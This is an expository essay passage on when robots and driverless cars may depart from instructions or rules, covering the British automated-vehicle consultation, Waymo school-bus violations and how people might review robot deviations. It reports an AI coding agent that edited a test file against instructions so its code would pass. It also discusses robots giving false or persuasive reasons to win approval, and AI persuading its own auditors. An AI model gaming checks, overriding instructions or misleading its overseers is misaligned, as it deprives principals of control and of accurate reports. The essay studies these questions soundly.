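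Wen and Williams call their formula naive. Embarrassment probably doesn't double when the audience doubles, the victim may not want a robot to speak up for them, and a harsh reply may teach a lesson that a gentle one would not. Someone also has to tell the robot how serious each wrong is. They warn that a robot giving too much weight to the benefits of harshness could start looking for opportunities to shame people in public.

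### When a robot acts instead of stopping

Most of the refusals in these studies deprive nobody of anything worth having. Gabbie does not get wet, the wallet is not opened and the crate is not lifted. Some of the refusals may not violate a norm, because an order to throw hot coffee at someone is not legitimate. To learn how people react when a robot breaks a norm by refusing, researchers would need to use commands that the principal had every right to give. They would also need cases in which the refusal did some harm or the robot had misjudged the situation.

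A robot has to get more judgments right when it acts on its own initiative than when it declines an instruction. To refuse the son's order about the morning reminders, Maria's robot only has to recognise that they would be cruel. Before giving her a sedative that he has forbidden, it has to judge that her panic is dangerous, that the drug is safe for her, that nothing milder would work and that there is no time to reach him. People who trust the robot to recognise a cruel order may not trust it to make all of those judgments. The nursing-robot experiments also suggest that people judge acting and declining differently, since participants judged a robot more harshly than a human for forcing medicine on a patient but not for disobeying the doctor by leaving the patient alone.

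Even a constructive refusal leaves the decision to the person who gave the instruction. The warehouse robot offers to bring a dolly, and the supervisor can say no. If the robot fetched the dolly and moved the crate without asking, it would replace the supervisor's plan with its own. Reporting someone also goes beyond refusing. Some participants in the online politeness study wanted to know whether the robot would tell Sam or anyone else what Riley had asked for.

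An experimenter could test these differences with the order to throw coffee at Gabbie. In one version the robot would only refuse, in another it would also take the cup away, and in a third it would report the person to their employer. The robot would have the same reason in all three, so any difference in blame or trust would come from how far it went beyond refusing.

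## Driverless cars and the breaking of traffic rules

Driverless cars already operate in public under written traffic laws. Human drivers sometimes break those laws for good reason, such as crossing a solid white line to avoid a child. Somebody has to decide in advance whether a driverless car's software may do the same. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* that a car can usually keep its passengers moving, protect other people and obey the traffic code all at once. The hard cases are exceptions in which safety conflicts with the code.

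Drivers also break traffic rules to save time or keep traffic moving. Protecting life could plausibly justify breaking a traffic rule, but sparing other drivers a delay is a much weaker reason.

### The British consultation

In November 2018, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which recommend changes to the law, opened a consultation on self-driving vehicles. They asked whether one should ever mount the pavement, slightly exceed the speed limit, or "edge through" pedestrians. According to Highways Magazine's *Driverless car consultation sparks debate*, the commissions offered these as examples of questions about when automated vehicles should be allowed, or even required, to depart from the rules.

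The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2019) analyses the 178 responses, which ran to more than 2,600 pages. Transport consultancies and professional bodies sent 18% of them, individuals 17%, and vehicle developers and lawyers 15% each. Safety and road-user groups sent 9% and disability groups 2%. The respondents had an interest in the outcome, so the counts do not measure public opinion.

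| Proposed violation | Purpose | Responses | How they divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount the pavement | Let an emergency vehicle pass | 124 | 70 in favour |
| Mount the pavement | Avoid a collision | 124 | 64 in favour |
| Mount the pavement | Keep traffic flowing | 124 | 46 in favour |
| Exceed the speed limit slightly | Any | 123 | About 60 said never, and about as many said sometimes |
| Edge through pedestrians | Any | 125 | About 60 strongly against, about 30 in favour |

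The figures for the pavement count only those who expressly supported each purpose.

### Mounting the pavement

Slightly more respondents would let a car mount the pavement to make way for an ambulance than to avoid a collision, although a collision may be the more immediate danger. Their reasons suggest that they also considered how the car would mount the pavement. A car can make way for an ambulance at walking pace, but a car swerving to avoid a collision reaches the pavement at speed, with little time to check who is there. Transport Systems Catapult, a research centre, warned that somebody could step out of a garden beyond the view of the car's sensors. It expected that swerving would only extremely rarely be the best option where the speed limit is 30 mph. The Chartered Institution of Highways and Transportation said that firm braking is often better.

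These respondents doubted that swerving would save a life, or thought that the car could brake instead. They did not dispute that saving a life matters more than staying off the pavement. Vignettes such as the mine dilemma usually specify whether the action would work and whether there is an alternative, so readers have no reason to question either point.

British law orders the purposes differently from the respondents. The Road Traffic Act 1988 gives a defence to a driver who leaves the road to save a life, which is close to a written exception. Respondents most supported mounting the kerb for an emergency vehicle, but the Highway Code, the official guide for road users, advises drivers not to do this.

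Supporters of letting automated vehicles mount the pavement to keep traffic moving warned of gridlock. Opponents, including the self-driving software company Wayve, replied that drivers' convenience should never put pedestrians in danger. In a separate poll by Disability Equality Scotland, 28 people, or 80% of those who answered, said that an automated vehicle should never mount the pavement for any purpose. One respondent asked whether deaf or blind people would know that an emergency vehicle was coming. A consultation can bring in objections like this from people who have faced such dangers themselves.

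### Speeding by a small margin

British police guidance allows a margin of 10% plus 2 mph before officers act on speeding, which comes to 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. The Crown Prosecution Service said that this margin concerns enforcement and doesn't permit anyone to exceed the limit. The extra 5 mph gives a car 36% more kinetic energy than it has at 30 mph.

In a survey of 2,201 motorists by the RAC, a motoring organization, 85% would allow an automated vehicle to speed within this margin for safety, 75% to avoid braking sharply where the limit drops, and 68% to maintain traffic flow. Support fell as the reason became less serious. The respondents may have been lenient because many drivers speed this way themselves, and pedestrians might have answered differently.

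Amey, an infrastructure company, gave an example of speeding for safety. A car is overtaking a lorry on a two-lane motorway when it detects a broken-down lorry ahead in its own lane, and it has to speed up to finish overtaking in time. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety rejected such examples, arguing that the software should keep the car out of these situations. This argument is convincing if the car could have seen the obstacle earlier or could still brake and drop back. If it could do neither, the conflict between safety and the speed limit is real, even if it is rare.

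Some respondents defended speeding to maintain traffic flow as a safety measure. Transport Canada, a government department, noted that differences in speed between vehicles can contribute to collisions, and the insurer Zurich thought slow cars might frustrate the drivers behind them. One expert in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) argued that comfort can also affect safety, because uncomfortable passengers may intervene and create a risk. Developers could use such arguments to defend almost any convenient violation, so a claimed safety benefit needs separate evidence.

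Transport Systems Catapult also objected that manufacturers would compete for customers by using the whole margin until it became the new limit. Someone judging one car in one story has no reason to consider this, but a regulator has to, because the permission would apply to every car on the road.

### Edging through a crowd

Under the commissions' definition of edging, a pedestrian who does not move "faces some chance of being injured". The question shocked many respondents. Professor John Parkin said edging implied that cars had rights equal to or greater than people's.

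Charles Fox, who uses game theory to study how cars and pedestrians interact, made the strongest case that driverless cars need to pose a small but credible threat. If pedestrians learn that a car will always stop, he argued, they will step in front of it every time and it will never get anywhere. He said the threat did not have to be a collision, and other respondents suggested an alarm or, to provoke debate, a spray of water. His argument supports making it unpleasant to block a car, but it does not show that anyone must risk injury.

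Several respondents distinguished between kinds of edging forward. The Freight Transport Association would accept it among moving pedestrians but not among those standing still. Apollo Vehicle Safety, a consultancy, distinguished creeping forward to encourage people to give way from deliberately touching them, which it thought would probably never be acceptable.

Golchoubian and Azad (2025), in *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?*, asked 116 people about a self-driving golf cart in a space without marked lanes. Participants still expected the cart to follow common traffic rules around groups of pedestrians. But they were rating how safe the cart's behaviour seemed, and the survey doesn't show what they would think of a cart that could never get through the crowd.

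### What became of the proposals

The commissions concluded that no digital highway code could set a precise rule for every situation, and they did not answer the three questions with a yes or no. Instead, they encouraged the government to consider a forum where developers and regulators could work out how existing rules apply. One aim would be to help the public understand when a car may cross a white line or mount the pavement. They modelled the forum on a working group in Singapore, where a technical standard ranks safety above traffic flow. The review's final report, in January 2022, recommended new laws to regulate the introduction and continuing safety of automated vehicles (Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, 2022).

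### A test based on risk

In *Ethics of automated vehicles*, Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) drew on the consultation to propose a general test. The car would estimate the risk of harm from obeying a rule and from breaking it, and would break the rule only if that lowered the overall risk.

Suppose a child runs into the road. If the car brakes in its lane, it has a 10% chance of hitting the child. If it swerves onto the pavement, it will miss the child but has a 2% chance of hitting a pedestrian it has not detected. Under the test, the car should swerve if the injuries would be equally serious. If the chance of hitting someone on the pavement were 12%, it should brake. The respondents who worried about people stepping out of gardens were in effect doubting that a car could estimate the risk on the pavement.

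The car also needs a common scale for comparing different harms. Reed and colleagues call this an "ethical goal function", a mathematical description of what a society values. They want legislators to set it after public deliberation and revise it as people gain experience with the cars. They reject an "ethical knob" that would let each owner choose how far to favour passengers over other people, partly because a selfish setting could lead the car to kill a pedestrian who would otherwise have lived.

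The proposal would have elected politicians choose the values but does not supply any, so it leaves the same gap as the vacuum-cleaning robot's weights. It also does not make clear how much convenience should count. A car that only minimised risk would never drive anywhere, so the function has to put some value on arriving. Unless safety always takes priority, a large enough saving in time could justify a small extra risk.

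Predictability also matters in deciding whether a driverless car should break a rule, because other road users rely on it to follow the rules, and a violation that seems safe may surprise the driver behind. Reed and colleagues cite a study in which automated vehicles were 4.8 times more likely than human-driven ones to be struck from behind, probably in part because of where and when they stopped at junctions.

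### Public opinion on a self-driving bus

In *Self-driving but guided by people*, Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023) surveyed people in the UK about a self-driving bus to learn which values the public would choose. Respondents rated their agreement with each statement from 0 to 10. The researchers analysed 1,502 responses, mostly from people recruited through Facebook.

| Statement | Mean agreement |
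|---|---|
| The bus should not break the rules to avoid holding up traffic, for example by crossing double white lines to overtake a cyclist at 14 mph | 7.68 |
| The bus should break the rules to avoid a collision, for example by swerving across double white lines to avoid a pedestrian | 7.32 |
| The bus may take more risks to catch up after a delay | 3.39 |

The first two statements involve the same road marking, so they compare convenience and safety fairly directly. Their wording weakens the comparison because one says "should not" and the other "should", so people who tend to agree with any statement would have raised both averages. The low rating for catching up after a delay suggests that the opposition to breaking rules for convenience is real, because agreeing with that statement meant accepting more risk.

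Fifteen people also took part in two workshops of about three hours each, and they strongly suggested that self-driving vehicles must always obey the rules of the road. The study's main findings include a preference for obeying the rules by default even when breaking them would help an emergency vehicle, although this was the reason for breaking rules that had the most support in the consultation. Reed and colleagues suggest that people may have understood the scenarios or the technology differently. People may also endorse strict obedience in general until they consider a specific case, such as a pedestrian in front of the bus. The team recommends showing participants simulated driving and asking which behaviour they would accept.

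### Robotaxis and school buses

In Austin and Atlanta, robotaxis run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, repeatedly passed stopped school buses with flashing red lights. These are the best-documented violations by driverless cars on public roads, and they served neither safety nor, apparently, convenience. By January 2026, cameras on the buses had recorded 23 violations in Austin, and Atlanta's schools had counted nine (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating while pupils were travelling to and from school.

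The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2025, and Waymo recalled the software of more than 3,000 vehicles that December. In November 2026 the regulator began to examine whether the recall had worked because, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, most of the incidents had come after the fix. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

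Waymo's chief safety officer had earlier said its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week. Both statements defend the company's record without explaining why a car should have passed a bus. The record is also hard to judge from reported violations alone, because nobody has published a comparable count for human drivers on the same streets.

Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes how one such violation happened, according to preliminary findings by the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal agency. In Austin on 12 January, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other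 vehicles also passed the bus.

This was a mistake about the facts, so the next question on the path model is who could have prevented it. Regulators are asking much the same thing. The case also bears on a popular answer in the British consultation, that a person in the car should take over when it might need to mount the pavement or edge through a crowd. Several respondents wanted this, including the Automobile Association and the Crown Prosecution Service. In Austin, the car did refer the question to a person, and it would have obeyed the law if it had stayed where it was.

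A bus camera would have recorded the same violation if the car had passed the bus deliberately, perhaps to make way for an ambulance. In an experiment, the researcher decides why the robot broke the rule and can tell participants, whereas investigators had to obtain the exchange with the remote assistant to find out why the car did. Incident reports can show whether a fault returns after a repair, which a single vignette cannot. But they are a poor guide to how people judge justified violations, because people are unlikely to complain about a car that crosses a white line to avoid hitting a cyclist.

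The police can fine a human driver who illegally passes a school bus, but when a driverless car does so, every car running the same software may have the same fault, so the remedy is often a recall. On 30 November, Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. An officer's signal normally overrides the traffic lights, so a car that drives on when the light turns green, despite an officer's raised hand, is following the usual norm when it should break it.

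## Whether human acceptance can check a robot's deviations

A robot is a poor judge of whether it was right to depart from its instructions, because if it has a badly chosen weight or ranking, it will approve of the mistakes that result. People could judge instead, with a deviation counting as warranted if suitable people would accept it after hearing what the robot did and why.

A good argument for the proposal is that norms are demands that members of a community make of each other, so the community's verdict is evidence of which norm matters more. People can also catch errors in a robot's ranking of norms that the robot can't detect. For example, the shopping robot's user would catch the error if the robot defended a theft.

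Still, people can accept a deviation that was not warranted. Maria's daughter might accept the lie because the robot says her mother weeps at the news of Steven's death, when in fact Maria takes it calmly. How much acceptance tells us depends on five assumptions:

- The judges know the relevant facts.
- The reason the robot gives is the one that led it to act.
- The judges respond to the merit of the reason and not to the way the robot puts it.
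- They agree with each other well enough to reach a verdict.
- Their verdict reflects what the principal wanted as well as the community's norms.

Researchers have debated a related idea, the moral or ethical Turing test, which adapts Alan Turing's test of whether a judge can tell a machine from a person in conversation. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes a version in which an AI system and an ethicist resolve the same dilemmas. In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) argue that such a test is not enough to evaluate a machine's behaviour. They prefer verifying a transparent system that explicitly bases its decisions on norms. An acceptance check doesn't require the robot to pass for a human, but its judges may also see only what the machine shows them.

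### Review, approval and prediction

People can approve a deviation beforehand or review it afterward. A robot could also predict what they would say and act on that prediction without asking anyone.

Reviewers have time to gather evidence, but they cannot undo the act. They also know how things turned out, which can mislead them. They would probably praise the rule-bending robot for entering the bathroom if the resident had collapsed and criticise it if the resident was just slow, even though the robot made the same decision on the same evidence in both cases. To judge it fairly, reviewers would need to ask what it could have known at the time.

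Approval beforehand can prevent harm, but it takes time that the robot may not have if Maria panics and her son doesn't answer his phone. Approval from the principal also leaves no deviation to check, because it changes the instruction. Prior approval is a separate check only when it comes from someone else, such as a doctor or a remote operator.

The third option is a model trained on people's past judgments. The robot would deviate only if the model predicted that people would accept the deviation. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, collected the kind of data such a model would need. They analysed the answers of 301 participants across 25 scenarios about when someone may cut in line at a deli, an airport security check or a bathroom. In one scenario, a customer has dropped his soup spoon and wants a new one. In another, a customer wants to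 buy a soda.

Acceptance of cutting in line varied by degree across scenarios instead of being all or nothing, and no simple rule, such as "you may cut in if you aren't buying anything", explained the pattern. Participants also estimated how much better or worse off various people would be. Their judgments about cutting in correlated most strongly with their answers about what would happen if everyone in the same situation cut in. How much worse off the other people in line would be also mattered, but the benefit to the person cutting in had no effect.

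Awad and colleagues turned these results into a network in which features of the situation affect people's estimates of the consequences, and those estimates affect whether people accept the violation. A robot with such a network could estimate whether people in a queue would let it go ahead to fetch a spoon for its owner. But the study examined which factors depend on which, so it doesn't show how well the network would predict judgments of new cases. Awad and colleagues also point out that systems trained on examples go wrong when an exception differs greatly from their training data, and a robot is most likely to need an exception in unusual situations.

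They say they study what people think is right, not what is right. Even a perfect prediction of acceptance would therefore depend on the same five assumptions as acceptance itself. Prediction also adds a new problem, because a robot that searches for the action with the highest predicted approval will tend to find actions whose approval the model overestimates.

### What the judges know

Judges can have more information than the robot had. A family reviewing the lie to Maria could ask her doctor how she usually reacts to bad news, and ask someone with experience of dementia whether changing the subject would have worked. Participants in vignette studies have an even easier task because the experimenter tells them everything relevant.

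Outside an experiment, the robot may be the only witness. Maria cannot reliably report what it told her, and her daughter overheard the lie only by chance. If the robot says it tried changing the subject first, the daughter cannot check. A person can also approve a violation by mistaking the facts, as the remote assistant did with the school bus in Austin.

A review also covers only the deviations that people discover. If the robot lies to Maria every day and her daughter hears only one of the lies, the family might accept it as a kindness in a difficult moment, but they might judge a daily habit differently.

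### The stated reason and the real one

A robot with explicit rules can work out its justification from the same rules that produced the act, as the simulated shopping robot did. If the software works, judges have good grounds to believe the justification. They have weaker grounds when the robot runs on a language model. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the reasoning a model writes out often omits what drove its answer, although it remains useful for communication and monitoring.

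A self-driving car's written reasoning can differ from the process that produced its decision. In one imagined case, the car's vision system registers a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a static sign, while its written reasoning lists no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believed this reasoning would look for the fault in the wrong place. A panel judging the car's behaviour would make a similar mistake, because it would be assessing a decision that the car never made.

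The robot's real reason for lying matters because people also use their judgment of the lie to decide whether to leave the robot in charge. If the truth would have hurt Maria, perhaps this one lie spared her pain, even if the robot told it only to get back to the vacuuming. But a robot that lies for convenience will lie again when the truth would hurt nobody.

An invented example shows how much a false reason could weaken the check. Suppose robots deviate from their instructions 1,000 times, and 900 of the deviations are warranted. Judges accept 80% of the warranted ones. They accept 20% of the unwarranted ones when they know the facts, but 60% when the robot gives a false reason.

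| | Informed judges | Judges who hear a false reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warranted deviations accepted | 720 | 720 |
| Unwarranted deviations accepted | 20 | 60 |
| Total accepted | 740 | 780 |
| Unwarranted share of those accepted | 2.7% | 7.7% |

Without any check, 10% of the deviations are unwarranted. Among the deviations that judges accept, 2.7% are unwarranted when the judges are informed and 7.7% when they hear false reasons. Judges who hear false reasons also accept more deviations overall, 78% instead of 74%, so a manufacturer couldn't use a rising acceptance rate as evidence that its robots were making better decisions.

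Even when judges are informed, the reliability of their acceptance depends partly on how many of the robots' deviations were warranted. If only half were, 20% of the deviations accepted by informed judges would be unwarranted, as would 43% of those accepted by judges who heard false reasons. Rejection is weaker evidence than acceptance in the example, because 180 of the 260 deviations that informed judges reject were warranted.

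A robot can give false reasons without intending to deceive. If designers reward it whenever people accept its deviations, it can earn the reward by choosing better actions or by giving reasons that people like better. Unless someone checks the reasons, the reward does not favour the better actions.

### Good reasons and persuasive ones

People do not accept every reason a robot gives. For example, they doubted the robot that claimed to have been eating cookies with friends. But that robot gave only one short reason, which people could assess from everyday experience. A robot that answers follow-up questions can say much more, much of it about things its listeners cannot check.

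In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people to test how persuasive AI systems can be in text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI shifted opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

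The AI's advantage seems to have come from the number of claims it made. When the researchers restricted it to short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their impression that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with the proportion of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

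None of these AI systems was defending its own actions, and the participants had no records to check the systems' claims against. The participants also didn't know the system they were talking to, while a family may know its robot's habits. Still, the results suggest that letting a panel question a robot at length could make the panel's verdict worse. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI system whose goals differ from those its overseers intended could persuade the people who audit it.

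Limiting the robot to a brief statement during a review would reduce its influence but not remove it. The restricted AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters, who still shifted opinions by 9.7 points. A second review some months later might help more. When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a family that must decide this week whether to keep a robot cannot wait that long.

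The wording of the case also affects judgments, even without a persuasive robot, as it did in the mine experiments. Someone other than the robot should therefore write the summary that judges read. That person should also ask the judges whether they accept the deviation rather than whether they trust the robot, because a justification can restore trust among people who still disagree with the act.

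### Disagreement among the judges

People readily agree in clear cases, such as the childminding robot and the film. Disagreement can also be useful, because designers can learn from it that a robot should ask before it does the same thing again.

Human acceptance is a less useful check when a robot has to act and people remain divided, as they were over several reasons for cutting in line. In *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, Coggins and Steinert (2023) imagine a vote in which 51% of people want a robot to follow a norm and 49% do not. However the designers program the robot, about half of the voters will think it behaves badly. A larger majority would not settle the matter either. Coggins and Steinert point out that most white Americans once supported racial segregation, and a robot that followed their view would have helped to enforce it.

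The verdict also depends on who the judges are. In another of their examples, a western European company asks people in the service industry how a robot receptionist should behave, and they say it should ask visitors to remove clothing that covers the face. Most visitors comply without thinking about it, but Muslim women may feel that the robot has disrespected their religious dress. If the robot made an exception for them, a panel drawn from the same industry might call it an unwarranted deviation.

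Adding judges helps only if they have the right facts. Suppose the percentages in the invented example describe individual judges, and three of them vote independently, with the majority deciding. When they know the facts, the panel accepts about 90% of the warranted deviations and only 10% of the unwarranted ones, which is better than a single judge on both. When all three hear the same false reason, the panel accepts about 65% of the unwarranted deviations, slightly more than the 60% a single judge accepts.

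People's verdicts can also change over time. Coggins and Steinert note that many Europeans stopped shaking hands within weeks when COVID-19 spread. A model trained on the previous year's judgments would have predicted disapproval of a robot that refused a handshake. Robots may also change the norms themselves. For example, people who regularly use voice assistants can start to sound abrupt with other people. If robots often tell comforting lies, families may come to accept the lies only because they are used to them.

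### Community norms and the principal's wishes

Even judges who agree with each other may be applying a norm that few of them believe in. Social scientists call this pluralistic ignorance. People privately dislike a norm but follow it because they think everyone else supports it. Coggins and Steinert cite a study of college students who disliked binge drinking but joined in to avoid alienating their friends. They thought their dislike was unusual, but many of their fellow students shared it.

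This could distort a verdict in either direction. In a care home, for example, every member of staff might think the eight o'clock bedtime is too early but believe that the others want it. If a robot let a resident stay up to finish a film, the staff might all condemn it in a meeting for something each of them would have liked to do. Coggins and Steinert suggest using discussions and focus groups to ask people whether they really endorse a norm or only think that others expect it of them. Asking each person in private first would probably help.

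The principal's wishes can also differ from what other people accept. When Awad and colleagues' participants decided whether someone could cut in line, they considered the cost to other people but not the benefit to the person cutting in. They might judge a robot that cuts in for its owner the same way. That seems reasonable for deciding whether the robot wronged the people in line, but it doesn't tell us whether the robot did what its owner wanted. Judges could consider the owner's wishes if someone explained them, but the robot often has to infer those wishes from an order alone.

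Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, model this problem mathematically. A person knows how much they value different features of an outcome, such as speed or tidiness, but sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve those values. The robot sees only the orders. It uses them to estimate what the person values, and then takes the action that scores best on its estimate. Two quantities describe the result:

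- Obedience is the probability that the robot follows the order.
- The autonomy advantage is the expected value to the person of what the robot does, minus the expected value of what the person ordered.

A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero. Milli and colleagues prove that if the person sometimes makes mistakes and the robot's model of them is correct, the best possible robot has a positive advantage, so it must sometimes disobey. If the person never makes mistakes, the best robot always obeys. A robot can eventually gain more by disobeying someone who makes more mistakes, but it also takes longer to learn what they want because their orders are less reliable evidence.

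The result changes if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose an owner tells a robot to sweep the nursery with a broom. The robot considers only how clean the floor will be, and it scores vacuuming at 8 and sweeping at 5, so it takes the order for a mistake and vacuums instead. Its model does not include noise, but the vacuum cleaner will wake the baby, which reduces the value of vacuuming to the owner to 2. The autonomy advantage is 2 − 5 = −3, so the owner would have been better off with a robot that obeyed.

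In simulations, Milli and colleagues found the same pattern. Robots whose models lacked features disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more and still did better than one that always obeyed. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience while their models are unreliable.

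One proposed test would let a robot detect that its model is missing relevant features. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless. It considers each order separately, works out which values would best explain it, and checks whether those values would have led it to choose the same action. If its model includes the right features, the actions will nearly always match. If they often differ, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. This test does not require anyone to accept or reject what the robot does.

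A panel of strangers might not catch the mistake in the nursery. Like the robot, they wouldn't know about the baby, so they would probably accept the explanation that the vacuum cleaner cleans better. The owner would object immediately, and the robot's designers would learn from the objection what its model was missing.

But the model assumes that the robot and the person want the same thing and that nobody else is affected, so it can't be used to decide what a robot should do when the principal wants something wrong. If Maria's robot refuses to remind her every morning that Steven is dead, her son's objection is poor evidence that the refusal was unwarranted, and other people's judgment should count for more. The principal's own verdict is usually the best evidence available when the robot claims to be serving the principal better than the order would have.

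Software agents already give reasons that a panel might accept but a principal might not. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents had to write code to a specification. The code would be accepted if it passed a set of tests, but one test contradicted the specification. One agent edited the test file despite an instruction not to, reasoning that the instruction was meant for normal cases and that the bug in the test made this a special case. It was right about the contradiction, so many people might accept its reason. The person who gave the instruction might still have wanted to hear about the bug and decide what to do. When the agents were told which requirement took priority, none cheated or edited the test file in 280 attempts. A principal can therefore prevent some deviations by setting priorities in advance.

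### Strengthening the check

Records that the robot cannot alter would help judges establish the facts. A care robot's records could include its instructions, what its sensors detected, the options it considered and each time it set an instruction aside. Reviewers could then pick deviations at random instead of waiting for someone to notice one. In the invented example, judges would accept 20 unwarranted deviations instead of 60 if the records exposed every false reason. But detailed records of Maria's home would intrude on her privacy, so the family would have to decide who may see them and how long to keep them.

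The robot's reasons should also come from the procedure that made the decision. If a robot follows mathematically specified rules, engineers can use formal verification, which checks a requirement against every possible run of the program. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* notes that this is probably unrealistic for a complete, complex robot. Engineers can instead test the robot in a wide range of simulated situations, but they may miss the one that matters.

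A robot without explicit rules needs a different test. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of a language model's behaviour by changing the situation and checking whether the behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. In one case, a model misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code would produce, and the proposed explanation was that the names "max" and "min" had misled it. The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts with those names, but only once with neutral names. Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of the explanations they collected sound compelling but are probably partly wrong, so they rely on the measured changes.

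Maria's family could ask for a similar test. If the robot says it lied because the truth would hurt her, the manufacturer can simulate the same conversation with a patient who takes the news calmly. If the robot still lies, its stated reason is at best incomplete. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) takes another approach, scoring a system's reasoning before its verdict separately from the justification it gives afterwards. A large gap suggests that the justification is mostly rhetoric.

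Finally, the judges should include people whom the deviation harms or disadvantages. They may notice harms that nobody else considers, such as the danger to deaf or blind pedestrians raised in the Scottish poll. They may also be stricter than onlookers, as the students in the simulated mission perhaps were with the partner that put speed before their safety. Coggins and Steinert also recommend involving marginalised people when designers choose a robot's norms.

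People made worse off by a deviation can be biased too. Someone at the back of a queue has a reason to object to anyone who cuts in, even a diabetic who urgently needs sugar. A fair panel would therefore also include people whom the deviation protects. Some of those affected cannot take part. Maria, for example, may not remember the lie, so someone would have to speak for her, preferably someone who does not benefit from her being a quiet patient.

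The judges' verdict must also have consequences. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) summarises the computer scientist Michael Winikoff's argument that people can come to trust an autonomous system only if it can explain decisions that harm its user, engineers verify its important behaviour, and users have some form of recourse. For Maria's family, recourse could mean the power to change the robot's rule about lying, or a claim against the manufacturer if the robot breaks the new rule.
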